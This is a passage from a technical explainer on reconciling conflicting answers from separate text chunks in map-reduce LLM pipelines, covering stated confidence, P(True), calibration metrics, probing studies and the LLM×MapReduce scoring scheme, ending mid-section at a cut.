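# Using a language model's stated confidence to reconcile answers from separate chunks of text

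## Why do separate chunks give conflicting answers, and what could a confidence score add?

A language model can answer a question about a long text by answering it separately for each chunk and then merging the answers. If the answers disagree, one way to choose between them is to have the model score how likely each answer is to be right (its stated confidence) and use the scores to guide the merge. In *LLM×MapReduce*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) also put scoring principles and scored examples in the prompt so that the model would score every chunk by the same standard. They called this in-context confidence calibration.

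In Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*, someone secretly pays for Pip, an orphan, to become a gentleman. For the first half of the book, Pip assumes the money comes from Miss Havisham, a rich recluse whose lawyer brings him the news. In chapter 39, Abel Magwitch, a convict whom Pip fed as a boy, reveals that he sent it. A model that reads only an early chapter has good grounds to answer "Miss Havisham", while a model that reads only chapter 39 will give the correct answer, "Magwitch".

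The context window first made chunks necessary. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Great Expectations* is roughly a quarter of a million tokens long. Llama3-70B, the open model in many of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, has a window of about 8,000 tokens, so the novel would have to be split into more than thirty chunks.

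The usual procedure has three stages, which Zhou and colleagues trace back to LangChain, a software library from 2022. In the map stage the model receives the question with one chunk and answers from that chunk alone, and the same happens for every other chunk. If the results are together too long for one window, a collapse stage sorts them into groups that fit and compresses each group into a single result of the same form, as often as necessary. In the reduce stage one last call, the reducer, reads what remains and writes the final answer. For chunks $x_i$, a question $Q$ and groups of map results $g_j$:

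$$s_i = f_{\text{map}}(x_i, Q), \qquad c_j = f_{\text{collapse}}(g_j, Q), \qquad a = f_{\text{reduce}}(\{c_1, \dots, c_K\}, Q)$$

All three functions are prompts to an existing model, with no training. The reducer receives only a few dozen short notes, not the novel. Some notes give Miss Havisham as the answer and others give Magwitch, so any information about the strength of the evidence has to be in the notes.

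Current models could take the whole novel in one call, but splitting it can still save money. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a price of $10 per million input tokens, which doubles for the full request once the prompt passes 272,000. An input of 600,000 tokens therefore costs $12 in one request and $6 in three equal ones. Anthropic charges its standard rate for long requests, so this saving depends on the supplier. Chunks can also be read in parallel on smaller machines. For texts of 128,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues needed at least four graphics processors to read the whole text at once, while their chunked version ran on two and finished sooner. Another reason to split is that accuracy tends to fall as inputs grow. On OOLONG, a test that requires tallying nearly every line of a 131,000-token input, GPT-5 scored 44% in a single read. In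 *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) raised the score to 56%, at about three times the cost, by having GPT-5 write code that passed slices of the input to a smaller model.

Splitting a document into chunks does not always improve accuracy, for example when the document fits in the model's context window and the answer lies in one passage. In *ChunkRank*, Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 long documents from two question sets of this kind, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. Reading in chunks and keeping the first answer returned gave 36% exact matches on NaturalQuestions and 59% on TriviaQA. A single call on the whole document gave 35% and 57%, a statistical tie, for almost the same number of input tokens.

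### Conflict and dependency

An inter-chunk conflict occurs when chunks give answers to the same question that cannot all be right. Sometimes the text causes the conflict, as with Pip's mistaken belief or a contract in which a later clause amends an earlier one. The model can also cause it by misreading a chunk, or by guessing when the chunk does not contain the answer and it should have returned nothing.

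Guesses of that kind are hard to avoid. In the experiments of Nautiyal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no answer for 36% of the NaturalQuestions chunks and 51% of the TriviaQA chunks. Even so, more than one chunk produced an answer for 70 of 100 NaturalQuestions questions and 58 of 100 TriviaQA questions. Some of those answers will have agreed, so these figures are upper limits on conflict. Nautiyal and colleagues also calculated that choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have scored 68% on TriviaQA, against 59% for taking the first answer. Better selection could therefore have corrected nine questions in a hundred. It could not have helped with the other 32, because no chunk had produced an exactly matching answer.

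In *A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) divided retrieved medical research abstracts into partitions, had a model answer from each, and counted the cases where the answers conflicted. The open model Mixtral resolved 171 of 217 conflicts correctly, and GPT-3.5-turbo resolved 225 of 313. Their workflow, BriefContext, has no separate scoring step, so these reducers resolved about three in four conflicts correctly from the content of the chunk answers. To be useful, a confidence score has to add something to what a reducer can already work out from those answers.

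A confidence score could give the reducer information about evidence it cannot see. Suppose the note from the early chapter reads "Miss Havisham, 0.6", because the chapter contains only Pip's inference, and the note from chapter 39 reads "Magwitch, 0.95", because Magwitch says so himself. The reducer then has a reason to prefer the second. But Pip is confident in those early chapters, and a model could easily write 0.9 for Miss Havisham. Each call sees only its own chunk, so the score can only reflect how well that chunk supports an answer, and it may strongly support a wrong one.

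Inter-chunk dependency is a different problem, in which the answer needs evidence from several chunks. If the question is how many times Pip visits Miss Havisham's house, one chunk might yield "two", another "one", and another "three". Each count is correct for its own chunk, and the reducer should add them up. But the counts can look like conflicting answers, and a reducer that picks the one with the highest confidence will be wrong however good the scores are.

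Addition works in that case because every chunk's output included what the reducer needed. Often the evidence is lost before the reduce step. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, use the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If one chunk holds 3 and 9 and another holds 5 and 7, the answer is 5. But if each map call follows the question literally, it returns the second-smallest number in its own chunk, so the reducer receives 9 and 7, and no weighting of those two can produce 5. Changing the map prompt so that each call returns its chunk's two smallest numbers fixes this.

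Xu and colleagues turn this into a general accounting. They measure a chunked system by its fidelity, the share of the ideal score that it keeps, and split that into three factors:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{aggregator}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The task factor is the score the best possible reducer could get if every chunk result were as good as the format allows. The aggregator factor is the share of that score the actual reducer keeps when given the same ideal results, and the model factor is the share that remains when real, faulty chunk answers replace them. Confidence scores can help a reducer discount faulty answers, so they bear on the aggregator and model factors. No factor can exceed 1, so if the task factor is 0.5 because evidence never reaches the reducer, the system can reach at most half the ideal score. In experiments on 128,000-token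 inputs, splitting helped with question answering, summaries and number-finding, but not with naming a masked character in a script, which draws on dialogue from all over the text.

Two later experiments had similar results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, Nautiyal and colleagues measured 34.6% for chunks and 55.1% for a single call. That comparison puts chunking at a disadvantage, because they deliberately split short documents into 256-token pieces and their rule selects one chunk's answer without combining any. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested a reduce step that did combine answers, using vision-language models, which read pages as images, and documents split into chunks of at most 100 pages. Accuracy was about the same as with a single request, and far below the 0.444 that the same approach reached on documents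 under 100 pages. The reducer could not recover evidence that was missing from every chunk's answer.

### What a useful score has to do

How well confidence scores can resolve conflicts depends on several separate properties. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reading, that a model that assigns 80% should be correct 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. Comparability across chunks means that the same score stands for the same chance of being right in every chunk.

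The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_m$ in bin $m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers stated with complete certainty. Because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, they report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

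The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $R$ the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones:

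$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

An AUROC of 1 means the score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it works on marks out of five as well as on probabilities. ECE and the Brier score need probabilities, so someone has to decide how likely an answer marked 3 out of 5 is to be right.

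Suppose a model gives ten answers, states a confidence of 0.9 for each, and gets seven right. All ten fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.7, so the calibration gap is 0.2. Each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The total is 2.5, so the Brier score is 0.25. The AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one.

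A second model always gives a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between chunks, because every chunk gets the same score. A third model gives 0.96 for each of its seven right answers and 0.92 for each of its three wrong ones.

| Ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stated at 0.9, seven right | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
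| All stated at 0.6, six right | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Seven right at 0.96, three wrong at 0.92 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 1.0 |

The third model has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, but it is the only one whose scores would help a reducer, because it scores every right answer above every wrong one. Someone deciding whether to trust the final answer would prefer the second model's calibrated 0.6.

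A high AUROC over a whole test set doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will help a reducer, which needs them to rank the chunks correctly within a single question. A model might state high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones, which raises the AUROC, yet give the same score to every chunk for any one question.

Pooled figures can also hide the fact that confidence scores aren't comparable across chunks. Suppose a model states 0.8 confidence for every answer, and its answers from narrative chapters are always right, while those from chapters full of dialogue are right 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero, even though 0.8 is too low for the narrative chapters and too high for the dialogue ones.

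This problem is older than large language models. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017) studied systems that gave a raw score to each possible answer in a paragraph, then took the highest-scoring answer from the whole document. When asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, one such system scored the correct "1,100" from one paragraph below "1,160,000" from another, which was an area in square miles. Clark and Gardner suggested two causes. First, training compared scores only within a paragraph. Adding the same constant to every score in a paragraph leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so nothing in training kept scores comparable across paragraphs. Second, the systems trained only on paragraphs that contained an answer, so they never learned to give low scores when there was none. A language model that scores each chunk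 in a separate call has a similar problem. It can't see the other chunks' answers when it writes "4 out of 5", so any common scale has to come from its training or the prompt.

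## How does a language model report confidence, and what does the number reflect?

Developers commonly get a confidence score for a chunk's answer in one of four ways. The model can write a number beside the answer, or it can judge the answer in a second call. The developer can also look up the probability the model assigned to the answer's words, or run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree.

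### Four ways to get a score

One extra line in the prompt can ask the model to state its confidence, for example by following the answer with a percentage. The model might write "Magwitch" and then "95%", and a program extracts the number. This works with any model that returns text. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, point out that the score adds only a few tokens, however long the answer is. But the model generates "95%" the same way it generates "Magwitch", and nothing in that process ensures that answers marked "95%" are right 95% of the time.

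The second method separates answering from judging. One call produces an answer, and another shows the model the question with that answer and asks whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, offered the model two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They did not need the model to write out a choice. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, so they read off the probability of each option. They called the result P(True). Some probability goes to other tokens, so *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by the total for the two words:

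$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.54 and "False" 0.06, P(True) is 0.9.

This is harder with reasoning models, because their first token is usually a marker that opens a passage of thinking. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) instead searches backwards from the end of the response for "true" or "false" and reads the probability there. If a supplier does not reveal token probabilities, the second call can ask for a written score from 0 to 100. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) used both this score and the token version. Some papers also call the written score P(True), although it is a stated confidence from a separate call.

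The third method uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, which the model has already computed. Multiplying them gives the probability of the exact wording, but the product shrinks as answers get longer: ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses the mean token probability instead, which is 0.9 in this example. Neither version handles paraphrase well. If a model is equally likely to write "Magwitch" or "Abel Magwitch", each wording gets at most half the probability, even if the model would never name anyone else.

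P(True) avoids that difficulty because the model judges one fixed answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared these True/False judgements with token likelihoods for two small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For Phi-2, the judgements had a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.21, against 0.23 for summed token likelihoods and 0.27 for averaged ones. The judgements also did better for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, though its scores were poor by every method.

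The fourth method ignores probabilities and looks at behaviour. The developer samples $M$ more answers $\hat{Y}_i$ to the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many match the original answer $\tilde{Y}$:

$$C_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]$$

Measuring agreement requires a way to decide whether sampled answers match, and for free-form answers this is often another language model. Agreement can be measured from text alone, but every extra sample takes more compute. In a chunked system, the model has to read the chunk again for each sample. It also has to reread the chunk in a second call for P(True), because otherwise it would be judging the answer from what it learned in training.

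The table applies this to *Great Expectations*, assuming a price of $10 per million input tokens and no discount for sending the same text twice. It excludes the cost of the output.

| Signal | Extra calls per chunk | Access needed | Input cost for the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0 | Text | $2.50 |
| P(True) | 1 | Token probabilities | $5.00 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0 | Token probabilities | $2.50 |
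| Agreement with ten more answers | 10 | Text | $27.50 |

### Which signal best separates right answers from wrong ones?

Early studies reached different conclusions about which signal to trust. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but it improved when the model was shown several of its own answers to the same question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models trained on human feedback. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for agreement among ten samples. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported weaker results for stated confidence. Scores mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and GPT-4's had an average AUROC of only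 0.627 across eight sets of questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its scores could not be used to identify the errors. For GPT-3.5, using agreement among five answers raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730.

Some of this disagreement came from the prompts. Yang and colleagues tried 17 prompts on 11 models and ten sets of questions. The simplest prompt from Tian and colleagues produced better-calibrated scores than the simplest one from Xiong and colleagues, especially in large models, and the two prompts describe the score in slightly different words. For small models, the most useful change was to ask for the probability that the answer is correct instead of a "confidence score". Longer, more elaborate prompts helped large models but harmed small ones.

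*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) tested two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same 100 TriviaQA questions. Each model answered and stated its confidence in one response, then scored that fixed answer in a second call. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so their P(True) is a number the model wrote. Each model also answered the question afresh in three more calls, and the agreement score was the share of those answers that matched the original. Meyer and colleagues dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because its answer was disputed, which left 99.

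| Signal | DeepSeek Flash ECE | DeepSeek Flash AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5 ECE | Claude Sonnet 5 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| P(True), written in a second call | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated and agreement | 0.032 | 0.973 | 0.075 | 0.926 |

The signal that took the least compute did about as well as any other, and far better than agreement. Agreement failed because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A right answer can at best tie with a wrong one that has unanimous support, and the AUROC counts a tie as half. DeepSeek's AUROC for agreement therefore could not have exceeded 0.78, even if every right answer had also had unanimous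 support.

These figures rest on very few mistakes. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, so each wrong answer determines a ninth of its AUROC. If one of them had received the highest score instead of the lowest, the AUROC would have fallen by 0.11. That is three times the gap between DeepSeek's stated confidence and its P(True), so nine mistakes are too few to rank those two. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is wider, but two such answers would close it. Averaging the two signals seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Sonnet, but neither change was statistically reliable.

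With so few errors, marking mistakes also matter. Automatic matching at first marked four of DeepSeek's correct answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong, for instance because "Hazell" did not match "James Hazell". A correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues found these cases by checking every apparent error by hand.

There is much more data on agreement between repeated samples, and it supports the same conclusion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave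 less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since its rank correlation with correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models and tests.

But Ding did not find that stated confidence was better. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The margins of error were far wider than the differences between these figures. In 11 cases the program could not extract a stated score. The strong results for stated confidence in the September comparison may therefore depend on the newer models, the easier questions, or both.

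### What happens when the wording changes?

Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence again in different words, keeping each answer fixed. One new prompt asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The new scores differed from the original second-call scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4% and 9% of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a system that discarded chunk answers below 0.8 would have treated those answers differently because of the phrasing alone.

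In a chunked system every chunk gets the same prompt, so a change that raised all the scores equally would not affect which answer the system selects. The changes here were uneven. One rewording lowered Sonnet's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.927 but raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944, and the other lowered Sonnet's to 0.909. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so a few answers could account for all of these differences, but they suggest that phrasing can change the order of the scores as well as their level.

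Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, ran a much larger test of rewording, with ten kinds of confidence score on 11 models. They defined three properties that a score should have:

- Robustness: the score should stay the same if the prompt changes but the answer does not. They used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".
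- Stability: answers that mean the same thing should get the same score.
- Sensitivity: answers that mean different things should get different scores.

To measure stability and sensitivity, they sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Stability is one minus the typical spread of scores within the largest group. Sensitivity compares the average score gap between the largest and smallest groups with the average gap inside the largest one.

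| Score | Question set | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | SciQ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Stated confidence | PopQA | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | SciQ | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | PopQA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly moved when they changed the instruction to answer. This looks more reassuring than Meyer and colleagues' September result, but Meyer and colleagues changed the request for confidence itself. The more serious problem is that stated confidence also hardly moved when the answer changed. P(True) responded more, as did the probability of the answer's tokens, at 0.17 on SciQ and 0.20 on PopQA.

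Low sensitivity can go unnoticed because the usual measures do not penalise it. Xia and colleagues simulated a scorer whose confidence depends on how hard each question is but not on the answer, which makes it useless to a reducer. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83 across 100,000 questions with ten answers each.

A stated confidence that mostly reflects the question would have the same weakness. But in their tests, Xia and colleagues asked short factual questions that the models answered from memory, so only the answer varied. In a chunked system the text varies too, which may move the score more.

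### What produces the number?

Two papers from March 2026 examine the internals of open models to find where their stated confidence comes from. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can read and change these numbers while the model runs.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They took the activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and put them in the same place after a high-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. They also stopped the model from attending to the question and answer when it produced the score, and this made almost no difference. They concluded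 that the model assesses its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a number.

A model's stated confidence reflects an assessment that differs from the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe the assessment as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, Gemma's stated confidence was no better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

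Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has better information about its accuracy than it reports. They used small open models from three families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on four sets of questions. They had a model attempt each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts this share from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it begins to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. The model's activations therefore contained a good estimate of its chance of success, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

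A second probe was fitted to predict the confidence that the model states when a prompt asks only for a rating. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, so the two can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They were nearly orthogonal, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be expected to be nearly orthogonal too.

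Two signals can lie in orthogonal directions and still be correlated, so Miao and Ungar made further checks. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets of directions in any layer was 0.40. The model therefore uses its internal estimate of its accuracy only a little when it states its confidence.

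They then looked for a direction that could change the model's stated confidence. They asked for confidence on the same question with 11 versions of the prompt, ranging from ones with a note strongly urging caution to one with no note. They subtracted the average activations of low-confidence responses from those of high-confidence ones to get a steering vector. Adding the vector while the model generated its rating raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Mistral's average rating was 65% without steering, 23% with the strongest downward steering and 99% with the strongest upward steering.

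The final method combines the two findings. For each question, the accuracy probe predicts how likely the model is to succeed, and the program chooses the steering strength that will make the model state roughly that number. The reported confidence is the average of 50 steered ratings. On MATH, this changed the ECE as follows:

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
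| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement comes from the probe, since steering only makes the model output the probe's prediction. A developer who can read the activations could use that prediction directly and skip the 50 ratings. Either way, the method needs a set of questions with known answers and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. The probe also estimates the model's chance of solving a question before the model answers it, so in a chunked system it could take the chunk's text into account but could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one drawn from the same chunk.

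### Does it help to reason first?

Miao and Ungar also found that the model's internal directions for confidence and accuracy were less aligned when a prompt asked for both an answer and a rating. They computed each direction by subtracting average activations, as for the steering vector. The two directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. When it asked for an answer too, the similarity was as low as −0.63, meaning that the confidence direction pointed away from the accuracy direction. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model's confidence reflects effort rather than competence.

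The experiment shows that asking for reasoning and a confidence score together changes how the model represents confidence. It doesn't show that written reasoning corrupts the score, which would be a problem for any system that asks for an answer and its confidence together. The combined prompt asks for the score first, and the researchers took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the score comes last.

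Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions and controlled how much it reasoned before stating an answer and a confidence. With no reasoning, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With about 220 tokens per response, most of them reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.72. On questions that only required recalling a fact, it rose from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 53%, so the reasoning mainly improved the model's judgement of its answers.

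Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal estimate of its uncertainty and has to discover it by writing out alternatives. That goes further than their evidence, because they looked only at what the model wrote. Miao and Ungar found a usable estimate in the activations of other models whose stated scores were poor, and Gemma's stated confidence was well above chance without any reasoning. Either way, a map call that reasons about its chunk before giving a score is likely to give a better one, though it uses a few hundred more output tokens.

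Podolak and Verma also gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and had it predict the final answer. They measured uncertainty by the spread of its predictions. When the reasoning was about 3,400 tokens long, this measure identified DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85. A reducer that receives each chunk's reasoning might therefore be able to estimate how reliable each answer is without a stated score. Stated scores would then be most useful when the notes are too short to include the reasoning.

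## How does LLM×MapReduce score chunk answers, and does the scoring help?

In LLM×MapReduce, the model answers from a chunk and states its confidence in the same call. The score becomes part of a short note that the model reads in later calls.

### What each chunk returns

The map prompt shows the model one chunk and the question, and warns that the chunk is only part of a longer text. It asks for four fields, in this order:

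- Extracted information: the facts in the chunk that bear on the question. The reducer needs these when the evidence lies in several chunks.
- Rationale: how those facts lead to an answer, with any assumptions the model had to make. Zhou and colleagues included it to make invented claims less likely in later stages.
- Answer: the best answer the model can give from this chunk.
- Confidence score: a mark out of 5 for how complete and reliable the facts and reasoning behind the answer are.

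For chapter 39 of *Great Expectations*, the extracted information might be that Magwitch tells Pip he earned the money abroad and sent it to him. The rationale would be that Magwitch names himself as the source, the answer would be "Magwitch", and the score would be 5.

The model scores the answer last, after writing out its evidence and reasoning, an order that Podolak and Verma's results support.

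If a chunk contains nothing relevant, the model should write "[NO INFORMATION]" as its answer, and later stages ignore that chunk's output. If the model guesses instead, the guess passes this filter, and a low score or weak rationale is the reducer's only sign that the answer is unreliable.

### What the scored examples teach

The scored examples are the same for every chunk. They use a short text about Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete.

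| Claim | Score out of 5 | Relation to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry can swim | 5 | Stated |
| Jerry will become an athlete in the future | 3.5 | Inferred |
| Jerry will become a swimming athlete in the future | 3 | Inferred |
| Jerry is strong | 3 | Inferred |
| Jerry can play chess | 0 | Not mentioned |
| Jerry likes talking | 0 | Not mentioned |

A claim is meant to score high if the text fully supports it, medium if the model has to infer it, and low if the text is unrelated to it. The question-answering prompt that Zhou and colleagues printed does not state this rule, so the model has to learn it from the examples. None of the examples scores between 0 and 3, and none is a claim that the text contradicts. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they mention separate prompts for retrieval, summaries, code and maths, which may use other examples.

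The Jerry scores make sense as grades of how well the text supports each claim, but they would make little sense as probabilities. A score of 3.5 out of 5 would then mean that an 18-year-old who wants to be an athlete has a 70% chance of becoming one, and a score of 0 would mean he certainly can't play chess.

In-context confidence calibration is therefore meant to put every chunk's scores on a common scale, where 3 always means something like "inferred", rather than to make answers marked 3 right 60% of the time. Because the scale measures support, scores from different chunks are comparable only if equally well-supported answers are also equally likely to be right.

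### How the scores reach the final answer

When a collapse stage is needed, the program fills each group with notes in order until the next one would not fit. A collapse call then turns each group into one new note with the same four fields.

The collapse prompt repeats the Jerry examples and instructs the model to give more weight to information with higher scores and to assign a new score based on the merged evidence and the original scores. But it gives no rule for calculating the new score. If two notes reach the same answer with a score of 3.5 each, the new score could stay at 3.5 because each is still an inference, or rise because two passages agree. The Jerry examples don't cover this case because each one scores a single claim against a single text.

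A collapse call can also settle a conflict before the notes reach the reducer. Suppose the notes on *Great Expectations* form two groups, and the first covers only chapters in which Pip believes Miss Havisham is paying for him. That group becomes one note naming Miss Havisham, however many chunks gave that answer. If most notes in the second group also name her, but the note from chapter 39 names Magwitch, the collapse call has to pick one name. If it picks the wrong one, the reducer's input may not show that any chunk named Magwitch.

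The reduce prompt contains the remaining notes, the question and the Jerry examples again. It explains that chunks may lead to different conclusions because each contains only part of the text, and it instructs the model to resolve inconsistencies by "weighing confidence scores". It gives no formula, minimum score or instruction to choose the highest score, so the reducer can choose an answer marked 3 with more persuasive extracted facts over one marked 5. This flexibility is useful, but without an explicit formula it is hard to tell how much the scores influenced an answer.

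The reducer returns only a rationale and an answer, so the user gets no confidence score for the final result. Zhou and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random, so the same chunk could receive a different score on another run.

### An example that does not need the scores

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the merge with a question about a version of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in which Sherlock Holmes is called Giorgio. The question is where Giorgio sends a boy named Cartwright to look for a cut-up newspaper. The options are a newspaper stand, the garbage, the printer's and Devonshire. Three chunks contain relevant information.

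| Chunk | Main evidence | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cartwright visits 23 hotels, and Giorgio suspects that the paper is in their waste baskets | Garbage | 3.5 |
| 1 | Giorgio tells Cartwright to check the previous day's waste paper | Garbage | 4 |
| 2 | Cartwright doesn't find the paper, and some hotels have newspaper stands outside | Newspaper stand | 1.5 |

The final answer is the garbage, which is correct. But a plain majority vote would give the same answer, because two of the three chunks chose it. The example shows that the scores agree with the evidence, but not that they are necessary. A better example would have one well-supported answer against two weak guesses.

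The example also leaves some doubt about how closely the model follows the scale. The inferences about Jerry score 3 or more, but the newspaper stand inference scores 1.5. A low score is sensible for such a weak inference, although none of the scored examples has an inference scored that low. Giorgio's instruction in chunk 1 nearly states the answer, yet it scores 4 instead of 5.

### Why a well-supported answer can be wrong

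The Jerry examples grade how well a text supports a claim. The reducer needs to know how likely the claim is to answer the question correctly, given the whole document. For a chunk $x_i$ that produces the answer $a_i$ to the question $Q$, these are different quantities:

$$\text{support}(a_i \mid x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(a_i \text{ correctly answers } Q \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

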